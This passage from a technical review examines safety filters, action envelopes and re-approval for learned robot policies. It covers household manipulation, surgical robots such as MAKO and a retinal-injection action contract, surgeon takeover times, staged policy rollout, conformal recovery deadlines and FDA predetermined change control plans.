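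Like SARA shield's proof, PACS's guarantee assumes limits on people's speed and on sensor error. PACS also works only for obstacles that eventually move away, because an arm that can only brake on its path would wait behind a stationary box forever.

### Training the policy for detours

For fixed obstacles, Huang and colleagues changed the demonstrations instead. Their method, InteR-VLA, keeps the number of demonstrations the same but varies the routes. In one version, people demonstrated curved and sideways routes on a table with no obstacle in the way. In the other, they steered past an obstacle on its left, on its right and over the top.

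| Training data, always with the filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct routes only | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied routes, no blocking obstacle | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

None of these 240 filtered runs ended in a collision. If the runs were independent, the rule for clean trials would put the collision rate for runs like these below about 1.2%. After training on varied routes, π0.5 still completed at least 55% of its runs when it faced new obstacles, either two boxes or an object with a curved neck.

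The policy still needed the filter despite the varied demonstrations. When the team switched the filter off in the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 35% to 50% of runs with unfamiliar ones. *CarryOn* (2026) similarly reports safety violations in 52.6% of simulated episodes despite fine-tuning on safe demonstrations.

A designer could have the robot brake for people, since they usually move on, and steer around furniture. Neither study tested that combination. Adding demonstrations also changes the policy, so someone has to decide which changes need new approval.

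### Hazards that distance does not capture

A robot carrying a full cup 30 cm above a laptop satisfies every distance limit, yet one jolt could ruin the laptop. Engineers can express this hazard as a geometric limit by closing off the space above the laptop whenever the robot holds an open container of liquid. A filter can enforce that limit like any other, but software first has to recognise the laptop and determine that the cup is open and full, which depth sensors alone can't do.

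Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tested whether a user could state the limit in words. Their filter receives the camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". A neural network estimates whether the proposed movement will lead to a violation. If it predicts one, the filter searches for a similar movement that the network rates as safe.

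In 50 simulated scenes where the robot had to move a block, this filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the robot wiped 6% of the dirt instead of 62%. The filter did better when the sentence named the next block to pick up. The robot chose blocks in the correct order in 80% of three-block trials, though it finished the stack in only 52%.

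The filter responds to the words. In the block-moving task, the robot touched an object in 26% of trials when the sentence named it as an obstacle, and in 74% when the sentence didn't mention it. With objects that weren't in the filter's training data, the collision rate for named obstacles doubled to 52%.

Better cameras alone would not fix this. When the filter received the exact positions of all objects in the block-moving task, the collision rate was still 46%. Tabbara and colleagues also mention spills and unstable stacks as reasons for using language, but they tested only avoiding objects and picking blocks in order. No one has tested whether such a filter could protect the laptop from the cup.

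### Vision-language models as judges of failure

A filter that learns limits from language needs a way to label failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could do this by showing eleven models 250 images in which the robot had disturbed a forbidden object and 250 in which it hadn't.

| Model | Failures it caught | Safe images it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
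| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |

Gemini had the highest accuracy, 75.8%, but missed almost half the failures. RoboBrain caught the most failures, but it raised a false alarm on nearly two-thirds of the safe images. Half the images in this test showed failures, but failures would be rare in ordinary use. If one image in 100 showed a failure, Gemini would raise about eight false alarms for every failure it caught.

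A single image may also provide too little information, because the definition of failure included any disturbance from the object's starting position, and a picture taken afterwards doesn't necessarily show where the object started. Newer models may do better. For now, Tabbara and colleagues think these models might help label training data but aren't reliable enough to define the limits of a working filter.

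### Which guarantees rest on mathematics

Proofs can show that a robot's commands are safe given a known obstacle, but not that the robot has found the obstacle or identified it correctly.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The arm and the held object won't touch anything in the map | A proof, if the arm follows its commands, the object stays in place and no obstacle moves too fast |
| The arm can stop on its path before an unsafe contact with a person | A proof, with assumed limits on the person's movement and on sensor error |
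| The map contains every obstacle | Sensor placement and measurements at the site |
| The object the robot may touch is the right one | Learned recognition |
| The cup is full and the object below it is a laptop | Learned recognition |
| The robot will finish its task after a correction | Training data and trials |

Some filters also offer weaker guarantees. Park and colleagues call their clearance formula a practical margin, not a formal proof that the robot avoids collisions. The filter in *X-Safe* (2026) confines an arm to regions that should be free of collisions, but the proof shows only that a region is unlikely to contain many collisions.

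Learned predictions can also fail in a way that ordinary accuracy figures don't show. Bolla tested a filter that simulates several of the policy's proposed chunks and picks a safe one. With a perfect simulator, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on two benchmarks. Bolla also trained neural networks to replace the simulator. They were good at recognising dangerous situations, but when given one safe and one unsafe chunk for the same situation, they rated the safe one higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The perfect simulator is too slow to use in practice, since it took 5 to 8 s whenever the first proposal was unsafe.

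How accurate perception must be depends on the kind of filter. In Bolla's tests, a typical position error of about 3 mm removed 70% of the benefit in one group of tasks and 34% in another. An episode counted as unsafe if an object moved more than 5 mm, so even errors of a few millimetres affected the results. Agarwal's filter keeps the arm out of a region around the hazard, and retained 92% of its benefit when that region was 25 mm out of place. For robots near people, a wide margin around a roughly known position is therefore safer than a precise prediction of contact.

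A filter's protection also depends on how it treats objects it can't identify. VLPSA avoids anything solid that its sensors detect unless the software has marked it as something to touch, so an unfamiliar object remains an obstacle. Agarwal's filter protects only the object that the vision-language model named. In 6 of 624 episodes, the model named the wrong object, and the filter didn't guard against the real hazard.

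## What does surgical robotics show?

Surgeons already approve action envelopes in routine operations. Before a knee replacement, for example, a surgeon can approve the region of bone to remove, and the robot restricts cutting to that region. This works well because bone keeps its shape during the operation, whereas soft tissue deforms. Researchers have tested learned surgical policies mainly in simulators and on artificial or animal tissue, and almost nobody has tested whether a surgeon could take over from one in time.

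### How much surgical robots do on their own

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that researchers often grade surgical robots on a six-level scale that starts at Level 0 (no autonomy). The table's definitions of the other five levels follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
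|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Makes the instruments more dexterous | Controls every movement |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out specific subtasks | Supervises |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Performs entire tasks | Oversees and can intervene |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs complete procedures | Intervenes very little |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the surgery | Nothing |

Most surgical robots are near the bottom of the autonomy scale. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. According to the thoracic surgery review, 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots are at Level 1 and 6% are at Level 3. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that surgeons still controlled operations in hospitals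 in September 2026. It also reports that the da Vinci 5 robot had just received European clearance for force feedback, which gives the surgeon more information without giving the robot more autonomy.

Sources disagree about the levels assigned to surgical robots. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, 2026) puts most commercial systems at Level 0. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone-milling robots and the lasers that reshape the cornea at Level 4, because they cut by themselves once the surgeon has approved a plan. The levels describe how much of the work the robot performs, not how tightly people have limited it, so a milling robot that follows an approved path exactly can be at Level 4 with almost no freedom.

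### Approved boundaries in bone

To set up a virtual fixture for a knee replacement, the surgeon first chooses the size and position of the implant, sometimes on a CT scan. This determines what bone to remove. The surgical team then matches the plan to the patient's leg by locating known points on the bone, a step called registration. During the cut, the system tracks the tool and compares its position with the boundary.

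*Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools* (Souipas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of enforcing the boundary. With Stryker's MAKO, the surgeon moves a cutting tool mounted on a robot arm, and the arm's motors push back at the edge. Smith & Nephew's NAVIO is handheld and doesn't restrict the surgeon's hand. Instead, it slows or stops its burr, a small rotating cutter, at the edge.

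A robot needs strong motors to push back when the surgeon reaches a boundary, because the surgeon has to feel the difference between the boundary and the bone. Grinding a pig's skull takes 14 to 23 N, and drilling a human thigh bone takes 176 to 198 N. Designers can also set the resistance low enough for a surgeon to push through it on purpose.

A boundary that only resists the operator's movement needs a margin, because the tool can cross it. Souipas and colleagues tested their own small robot, which pushes back when the operator tries to leave a permitted region. On average, the tool went 2.70 mm past the edge and stayed outside for 0.76 s. When the boundary surrounded a forbidden region, the robot kept the operator out in every attempt.

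The accuracy figures that Souipas and colleagues cite for commercial systems come from cadavers, not patients. In total knee replacements with MAKO, three cuts to the thigh bone were off by 0.4°, 0.8° and 0.5°. Surgeons working by hand were off by 4.7° on the first of these cuts and 2.3° on the third. Across a cut 5 cm long, an error of 4.7° puts one end about 4 mm out of place, while an error of 0.4° moves it about a third of a millimetre. NAVIO's average error was 2.0° in total knee replacements and 1.23° in partial ones. The figures come from separate studies, so we can't use them to rank the two systems. They measure how closely the cuts followed the plan, not whether patients walk better afterwards.

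In clinical trials, ROBODOC, a robot that mills the cavity for an implant by itself while the surgeon supervises, left a smoother surface than surgeons did by hand and followed the plan more closely. Yip and Das (2017) report this result in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* without giving figures. They see little technical reason for a surgeon to hold the MAKO robot's tool at all, and think surgeons do so mainly because of what the FDA considered safe to hand over to a computer.

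### When the tissue moves

If a surgeon approves a boundary 2 mm from an artery and an assistant then pulls the tissue 5 mm toward the tool, the artery ends up 3 mm inside the permitted region. The tool could cut it without breaking any limit, and the robot would record no error.

Bone can move too, for example when the patient's knee bends, but it moves as one rigid piece, so the system can use a tracker fixed to the bone to move the whole boundary with it. Soft tissue stretches and folds, so a few markers don't show where every part of it has gone. Yip and Das note that even inside the rigid skull, surgeons need new images during the operation because the brain changes shape.

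Souipas and colleagues distinguish static boundaries, which stay fixed, from dynamic ones, which the software updates as the tissue moves. CyberKnife, a robot that treats tumours with radiation, works similarly to a dynamic boundary. It tracks markers on a vest the patient wears, takes occasional X-rays, and uses the relationship between the two to estimate where breathing has moved the tumour.

A surgeon who approves a dynamic boundary approves a rule, such as "stay 2 mm from this artery", and relies on the tracking system to find the artery. The tracking system's accuracy therefore needs separate evidence. Souipas and colleagues also tried drawing a boundary during the operation by following a scalpel with a single camera, but their software located the tool correctly only 54.7% of the time.

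### Learned policies on animal tissue

In July 2025, *Science Robotics* published *SRT-H* (Kim et al., 2025), which describes a learned system that performs part of a gallbladder removal. One policy plans the next step and expresses it in words, and another turns those words into movements. Kim and colleagues trained the system on videos of surgeons operating on dead pigs. According to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, it performed 17 tasks in sequence, including grasping the gallbladder, placing clips and cutting with scissors. It can also take spoken corrections, such as being told to move an arm slightly to the left.

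The robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders, none of which it had seen before. Kim and colleagues report that it worked without human intervention, although people still gave it routine help. The experiment was *ex vivo*, meaning that the organs were no longer in a living body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%.

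*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) moves from bench testing to a living body with a learned policy for two-handed keyhole removal of the appendix. The policy was trained without any demonstrations collected on a robot.

Soft tissue also makes it risky to carry out a long chunk of movements without looking again. If the tissue slips after the policy has planned the chunk, the remaining movements may tear it. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates each chunk twice from slightly different random starting values. Where the two versions begin to differ sharply, the software discards the rest of the chunk and the policy plans again from new images. On artificial tissue, this raised the number of successful runs from 11 to 16 out of 20. With a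 needle, the number rose only from 11 to 12. Chance could easily account for either difference, but the method takes little extra computation and errs toward looking more often.

### No-go zones around a learned policy

*SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) adds a safety filter to learned surgical policies. Engineers mark a spherical or cylindrical no-go zone around something the tool must not touch. The filter uses a control barrier function to alter any command that would take the tool tip inside. It predicts where a command will lead using a learned model of the robot, and leaves a margin for that model's measured errors. A second limit keeps the robot near positions from its training demonstrations, because the model is unreliable elsewhere.

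The table shows results for two policies in simulated tasks with a cylindrical no-go zone. One policy learned by trial and error, guided by demonstrations, and the other learned only by imitating demonstrations. Each figure comes from 60 runs.

| Task and policy | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Safe successes, no filter | Safe successes, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a needle, trial and error | 98% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
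| Pick up a needle, imitation | 100% | 5% | 0% | 12% |
| Retrieve gauze, trial and error | 72% | 0% | 12% | 68% |
| Retrieve gauze, imitation | 75% | 18% | 13% | 20% |

The filter helped every policy, but the imitation policy rarely recovered after being pushed off its usual path, like the household arm with its sponge. The 18% collision rate seems to conflict with the paper's theorem that a robot that starts safe stays safe, but the theorem assumes that the model's errors stay within the measured bound and that the filter acts continuously. At least one of these assumptions probably failed in the runs with collisions.

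On a real surgical research robot, the unfiltered policy entered the no-go zone in all ten trials, and the filtered policy entered it in none. The researchers specified the locations of the zones, which never moved. The sphere had a radius of 40 mm, whereas only a few millimetres may separate a surgeon's scissors from an artery. The filter also checks only the tip of the tool, so the shaft could still press on something. Hu and colleagues plan to use cameras to find the zones, so the protection would depend on recognising anatomy correctly.

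### Limits that change during the operation

A no-go zone can stay the same for a whole task, but some movements are safe at one stage of an operation and dangerous at the next. Before a needle enters the eye, the surgeon moves it sideways to aim, but once it is inside, the same movement can tear tissue.

*Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines separate limits for each stage of a simulated injection beneath the retina. Distances here are in micrometres (µm), or thousandths of a millimetre.

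| Phase | Permitted movement | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming outside the eye | Any direction, and turning | A full-size command moves the needle 500 µm or turns it 2° |
| Entry | Forward along a locked line | A minimum step forward, and at most 500 µm per step |
| Insertion | Forward along the same line | At most 150 µm per step, less near the target, and no forward movement in the last 35 µm |

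The line locks when the needle is within 250 µm of a point just outside the eye, aims within 1.5° of the planned direction, and would pass within 25 µm of the planned entry point. Ordinary program logic controls when each phase begins, so the neural network can't unlock a movement early.

The network outputs five numbers at every step. A program called the action contract sets the forbidden ones to zero and trims the rest to their limits. A decoder then turns the result into a needle movement. After the line has locked, the needle can't move sideways, whatever the network outputs.

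You et al. ran 1,500 simulated injections with each controller. A run counted as completed if the needle reached the insertion phase on an accurate line without a serious violation, so a completed run could still miss the target. A hard violation is any event the simulator classifies as fatal to the procedure.

| Controller | Line locked | Completed | Within 50 µm of target | Within 35 µm of target | Hard violations |
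|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 90.47% | 12.27% | 11.73% | 11.73% | 3.27% |
| Same network with contract and decoder | 90.47% | 90.47% | 85.47% | 64.80% | 0% |
| Full system | 94.27% | 94.27% | 80.27% | 64.40% | 0% |

The first two rows use the same trained network. It aimed equally well both times, but without the contract it usually failed after the line had locked. With the contract, it completed every run that locked the line. The contract improved performance by removing choices the network tended to get wrong, whereas safety limits usually reduce a robot's performance somewhat, as the UR10e's speed limiter did.

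Some of the improvement may have come from pushing the needle forward rather than restraining it. In a separate audit of the full system, You and colleagues switched off one rule at a time for single commands. Removing the minimum step reduced the commanded advance by 0.70 on the network's normalised scale, while removing the speed cap during insertion increased it by only 0.28. The minimum step is not a safety limit, and in a real eye it could force the needle onward against unexpected resistance. A surgeon should be wary of approving it without a rule that lets the needle stop.

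The full system adds separate network outputs for each phase, a learned brake near the target, and extra training on failed aiming attempts. It completed more runs than the contract alone, but did no better at 35 µm and did worse at 50 µm.

No run of the full system caused a hard violation, but 448 of its 1,414 completed runs ended more than 35 µm from the target. The limits make some misses unavoidable. If the needle travels an illustrative 20 mm inside the eye, an aim that is off by 1.5° passes the check but misses the target by about half a millimetre. Arriving within 35 µm requires an aim accurate to about 0.1°, and the aim cannot be corrected after the line locks.

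The stop rule also leaves little room for error. If the needle halts 30 µm short, it can be at most 18 µm to the side and still count as a success. But the rule probably explains few of the misses, because switching it off for a single command moved the needle only 0.34 µm farther.

A tighter aiming check would prevent some misses, but more runs might then end before the needle entered the eye. Surgeons would have to decide how to balance misses against unfinished runs, because an injection in the wrong place can also harm a patient, even though the simulator doesn't count it as a violation.

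The simulator leaves out bending tissue, contact forces, sensing errors and any delay between a command and the movement. The needle is always exactly where the software places it, and the eye never moves. You et al. state that the distances they used are design values for the test, not clinical tolerances. They also calculated joint positions for five robot arms and found that two could follow every planned movement, but this check used no physical robot. The results therefore support the logic of the contract but provide very little evidence about injecting a living eye.

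The contract also makes the robot's behaviour easier to investigate afterwards. The system records the network's output, each change to it and the final command. You and colleagues recalculated all 96,350 commands exactly from these records. They then planted 2,496 rule violations and tested whether they could tell which rule had been broken. They could not tell in any case from the outcome of the run alone, but could in 44.2% of cases from the final command and in all cases from the full record. A hospital that kept only outcomes could therefore know that an injection had missed but not which rule had been broken.

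### Can a surgeon take over in time?

Experiments that measure how quickly surgeons take over from an autonomous tool are very hard to find. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of robots that assist surgeons autonomously. About 62% used artificial models of the body, and the rest used simulators or tissue outside the body. The studies mostly measured workload and task time. *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model* compares three levels of autonomy in eye surgery by needle positioning and workload rather than by takeover. Surgery seems to have no dataset comparable to the 520 takeover cases that researchers have pooled for cars.

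Simple reaction times set a lower limit on how quickly a surgeon can respond. In *Comparison of Reaction Response Time between Hand and Foot Controlled Devices* (Pfister, Lue and colleagues, 2014), 47 medical students and eye surgeons looked through a microscope and released a switch when a green light came on. They took 0.318 s on average by hand and 0.329 s by foot. A surgical foot pedal takes another 0.064 s to spring back, bringing the total by foot to 0.393 s.

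In the 393 ms before the pedal came up, a needle moving at 1 mm/s would travel 393 µm, about 11 times the 35 µm tolerance. To stop within 35 µm, it would have to move slower than 0.09 mm/s. Software can respond much sooner. *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics* (Abayazid, 2026) reports that force-feedback devices often update 500 to 1,000 times a second, so such a device would complete roughly 200 to 400 cycles in the same 393 ms.

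A real takeover would almost certainly be slower. Pfister's participants knew the light was coming and how to respond, and the researchers discarded every response slower than half a second. A surgeon supervising a robot has to recognise that a plausible movement is wrong and then choose a correction. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that this requires constant monitoring and accurate guesses about what the robot will do next. The paper instead studies a robot that estimates its own uncertainty and asks for help, which works only if the robot detects the problem early enough.

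Experienced operators may not intervene sooner than novices. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of a non-surgical robot, they intervened later and closer to the point of failure because they gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Waiting is sensible when a robot is stuck near a wall, but it could be dangerous during eye surgery, when the robot may be holding a needle near the retina.

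A useful experiment would have surgeons supervise a robot operating on realistic artificial tissue while researchers introduced occasional faults without warning. The researchers could measure how long the surgeons took to notice each fault, whether the first correction was right, and how much damage the tool had done by then.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping a burr in bone is usually harmless because the bone stays where it is, but freezing a tool in soft tissue can be worse than letting it finish its movement. If the patient's eye moves while a robot holds a needle rigidly in place, the needle can tear the retina, and a gripper that freezes while pulling on tissue keeps pulling on it.

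Some eye surgery uses a small cutter that also applies suction. Pfister and colleagues explain that if the cutter draws in the retina by mistake, the surgeon has to release the pedal quickly to reduce the suction. A robot that froze with the suction still on would prolong the injury, so its emergency response has to stop the suction as well as the movement.

Surgical robots sometimes freeze during operations. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) reports a gallbladder operation on a live pig in which a veterinarian controlled the robot remotely. The robot stalled for 3.7 minutes of the 32.5-minute robotic part of the operation, and the team had to restart its software. The researchers left the stall out of their analysis of the robot's movements, then monitored the pig's general condition for seven days after the operation. One operation can't show how risky such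 a stall is, and no study seems to have measured how often a frozen tool injures tissue.

The fallback should therefore depend on the phase of the operation, as the permitted movements do in the retinal contract. The needle can stop if it is outside the eye. If it is inside, a backup controller could withdraw it along the locked line, where it has already made a path. That is safe only if the eye hasn't moved since the line locked, so the robot needs to keep tracking the eye during the withdrawal.

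## What must be approved again when the policy, the robot or the site changes?

A new policy can often run behind an existing safety filter without anyone verifying the filter again, because a proof that covers every possible command also covers the new policy's commands. The approver still needs new evidence on how often the filter intervenes and whether the robot does its job. A different tool, floor or speed limit can invalidate the proof, even when the software stays the same.

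### Four kinds of change

Retraining a neural network changes its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its output. The rest of the robot can stay the same, so retraining usually invalidates less of the evidence for the earlier approval than other changes do.

| Change | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New policy weights | Injury data, braking and delay measurements, and any proof that covers every command | How often the filter intervenes, task success, and anything the filter takes from the policy |
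| New task or tool | Sensing delay and the general method of proof | Hazard analysis, contact limits, stopping distance with the new load, and task trials |
| New site or body | Injury data and, if only the site is new, most of the filter's proof | Lighting, floor and foot traffic at a new site; mass, reach, brakes and sensors of a new body |
| New limits | Measurements within the range already tested | The proof with the new numbers, conflicts with other limits, and task trials |

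A one-minute tool change can cut a robot's safe speed by four-fifths. Thumm and colleagues' energy limits allow their robot arm to move at up to 0.48 m/s where a blunt tool could trap a hand, but only about 0.10 m/s with an edged tool.

A robot may need more distance to stop at a new site, even with the same brakes. When the wall robot drives down a ramp that drops 5 cm per metre, gravity reduces its 2 m/s² of braking by about 0.5 m/s², so its stopping distance from 2 m/s grows from 1 m to 1.32 m.

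Even a stricter limit needs a review. Suppose a site owner requires the robot to stay at least 1.5 m from people instead of 0.5 m. In an aisle 2 m wide, a robot that meets someone may then be allowed only to back up, possibly toward a staircase.

### Does a new policy leave the filter's proof intact?

Hobbs and colleagues state that engineers don't have to verify a filter again when they change the controller behind it. This is a large part of the appeal of runtime assurance, because companies want to update complex software quickly and verification is expensive.

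The claim holds for the wall robot's worst-case monitor, for which the engineers assumed full acceleration toward the wall at every check. A retrained network can't send a worse command than that, so the proof depends on the motors, the brakes and the 0.1 s between checks, but not on the policy.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies only a recovery mode. Engineers need an accurate model of that mode but not of the controller that normally runs the robot. The guarantee holds as long as the robot can switch to the recovery mode in time.

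The claim fails when the filter relies on the policy's usual behaviour. Suppose engineers notice that the old policy never speeds up near a wall, so they let the monitor wait until the robot is 1.2 m from the wall, instead of 1.42 m, before stopping it. That leaves enough room if the robot stays at 2 m/s. A new policy then accelerates at 2 m/s² just after a check at 1.2 m. By the next check, the robot is 0.99 m from the wall and moving at 2.2 m/s. It needs 1.21 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

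Some filters also take information from the policy. Park and colleagues' KNOWS uses a component of π0.5 to work out which object the arm is about to touch. After retraining, that component may give most weight to a different part of the image, and the filter could stop guarding an object the arm isn't meant to touch. A filter that shares an image-recognition network with the policy has the same problem, because retraining the policy also changes the filter. Even if they share only a camera, the new policy may block the filter's view more often by holding the arm in front of the lens.

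Accident estimates can also become outdated. The earlier figure of one accident in a million tasks was based on a policy that proposed a dangerous command in one task out of 1,000. If a new policy does so in one task out of 20, the same filter allows one accident in 20,000 tasks, or 50 times as many. Engineers measured the filter's miss rate on the old policy's mistakes, so the rate may also be higher for the new policy.

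A proof that covers every command still applies only to the limits somebody wrote down. A retrained household robot might start carrying full cups over laptops, which no distance limit forbids. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to people's confidence in the main controller and can't replace it.

An approver can ask whether the safety argument would still hold if the policy sent the worst possible command on every cycle. If so, it will also hold when the policy's weights change. If the argument relies on how the policy normally behaves, someone has to check that the new policy behaves the same way.

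### Releasing a new policy in stages

Software companies commonly release a new version to a few users before releasing it to everyone. A robot's owner can also introduce a change gradually, using the old policy or tighter limits to protect people while evidence about the change comes in. The criteria below are invented for the warehouse robot.

| Stage | What controls the robot | Example criterion for moving on |
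|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Nothing moves; the new policy processes old recordings | The filter would block no more commands than it did for the old policy |
| Silent running | The old policy, while the new one computes commands that nobody uses | Two weeks without a late command |
| Restricted limits | The new policy, in one zone at up to 1 m/s | At most 20 interventions in 3,000 tasks |
| Wider limits | The new policy at up to 2 m/s, adding one zone at a time | The same criterion in each zone |

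Offline replay and silent running can test a new policy's individual decisions but not long sequences of them. If the new policy would have turned left where the old one turned right, the next images come from a place the new policy would not have reached.

A trial under restricted limits tests how the new policy responds to the results of its own actions. At 1 m/s, the robot brakes in a quarter of the distance it needs at 2 m/s. But a slow trial shows little about how the policy behaves at full speed, so raising the speed limit is a further change that needs its own evidence.

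The team should set the criteria for going back to the old policy before the release starts, because a team that chose its threshold after seeing the results could justify either decision. Suppose the old policy triggers the filter once in 200 tasks, or about 15 times in 3,000. If the new policy is equally good and the tasks are independent, it has less than one chance in a thousand of triggering the filter 30 times or more. A count of 30 is a good reason to go back to the old policy, while a count of 18 could easily be chance.

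A rollback must restore both the old policy and the limits people approved for it, and the robot should stop before the switch. Rolling back doesn't help if someone has changed the tool or the floor in the meantime, because the evidence for the old policy may no longer apply either.

### Controllers that adapt while they run

Staged release works only if the policy stays the same between releases, but some controllers adjust themselves within seconds. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a spacecraft controller that works out during flight how its actuators have failed, for example when one pushes in the opposite direction to the command. In simulation, the controller recovered from 97.8% of these reversals when the faults were within the range it had trained on.

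A latched filter can stop such a controller from recovering after a fault. The spacecraft moves wrongly just after the fault, so the filter puts it into a safe hold before the controller can adapt. Shojaei proposes a recovery deadline, which gives the controller time to adapt and still lets the filter catch a failure to recover.

*Split conformal prediction* is a statistical method that can set such a deadline from earlier runs:

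1. Engineers cause n faults and record how long each recovery takes. A run that never recovers counts as infinitely long.
2. They choose α, the share of runs that may miss the deadline.
3. They sort the times from shortest to longest and use the one in position k as the deadline, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th shortest time is 8 s, the deadline is 8 s. The next run's time is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99, so it meets the deadline with a probability of at least 95%. The calculation works for any distribution of recovery times. With fewer than 19 runs, k is larger than n, and the method can't give a 95% deadline.

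The guarantee assumes that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information and the next run is like the earlier ones. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka, 2026) points out that moving systems typically violate this assumption, because each state depends on the previous one and conditions change over time. Using one recovery time per run avoids the dependence within a run, but it doesn't help if the actuators wear out or the faults become more severe.

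In Shojaei's results, a retrained controller scored only 57% to 67% on faults outside the training range. A deadline based on faults inside that range would not be guaranteed to hold for faults outside it. Adding four times as much training data from the same range made performance worse, so the variety of the faults mattered more than their number.

The 95% is also an average over all kinds of fault. If one fault in ten is rare, the controller could meet the deadline for 99% of common faults but only 59% of rare ones and still reach 95% overall. The recovery times also apply only to a particular controller, so new weights require a new set of runs, even where a proof about the filter would still hold.

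A conformal deadline limits how often the filter interrupts a controller that would have recovered, but it doesn't make waiting safe. If the spacecraft would hit something in 5 s, the filter has to act before then, even with the 8 s deadline. Shojaei reports that the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous with the certificate and that the system still caught failures to recover. The 94.5% measures how little the filter interfered, so an approver would need a separate figure for the risk.

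### Changing the limits of a robot in service

People can also revise an envelope because they have learned more about the site. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues at the Fraunhofer research institute IPA in Stuttgart tested this in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026). They put a depth camera in a working robot cell at each of two companies and recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. In each cell, a laser scanner already stopped the robot whenever someone entered the scanner's protective field.

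The software replayed the recorded movements against several possible fields and counted how many stops each would have caused. All the fields satisfied the separation formula, so the choice depended on output. With a smaller field, people who are only passing by stop the robot less often, but it has to move more slowly or brake harder.

For one cell, the software proposed cutting the protective distance by about 17%, from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. With the UR10e's values, the same cut would lower the permitted speed from 1.21 m/s to 0.96 m/s. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

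The 9% is weak evidence of what the method can achieve. Bajrami and colleagues describe no comparison cell, call their figures indicative, and could not publish the full data because of confidentiality agreements. The replay also assumes that people would walk the same routes around a smaller field, although they might move closer if the floor markings were moved closer.

The camera had no control over the robot. A safety engineer had to review each proposal and update the risk assessment if they adopted it. A tracking error could therefore lead to a poor proposal, but it couldn't disable the installed protection. The companies allowed the camera into their cells only on that condition.

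Even so, the two companies, the only ones the team could recruit, were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change meant a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German firms that install robots, in which 66% expected safety data to help with risk assessment but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation.

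Bajrami and colleagues suggest choosing the field at the planning stage, before there is an approval to reopen. This is hard because, as they also note, nobody knows the traffic around a cell until it is running. Traffic differed noticeably between their two cells, so a field that suits one cell may not suit another. Reluctance to reopen an approval is also a safety problem, since a company may leave a limit in place after it has become too loose.

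### Approving future changes in advance

Approving some changes in advance can reduce the work of revision. In the United States, a company applying to sell a medical device with AI software can include a *predetermined change control plan*, described in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA reviews the plan with the application, and the company can then make the planned changes without applying again, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

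A plan has three parts, according to StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. The table gives invented examples for a surgical robot that holds tissue out of the way.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the modifications | Retrain the policy on new recordings, with the same filter, tool and limits |
| Modification protocol | Run 300 trials on artificial tissue and reject the new policy if the tool enters a no-go zone in any of them |
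| Impact assessment | The new policy may pull harder on unfamiliar tissue; the force limit prevents injury, but the task may take longer |

Changes outside the plan still need FDA review. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the guidance describes the agency's current thinking and isn't legally binding.

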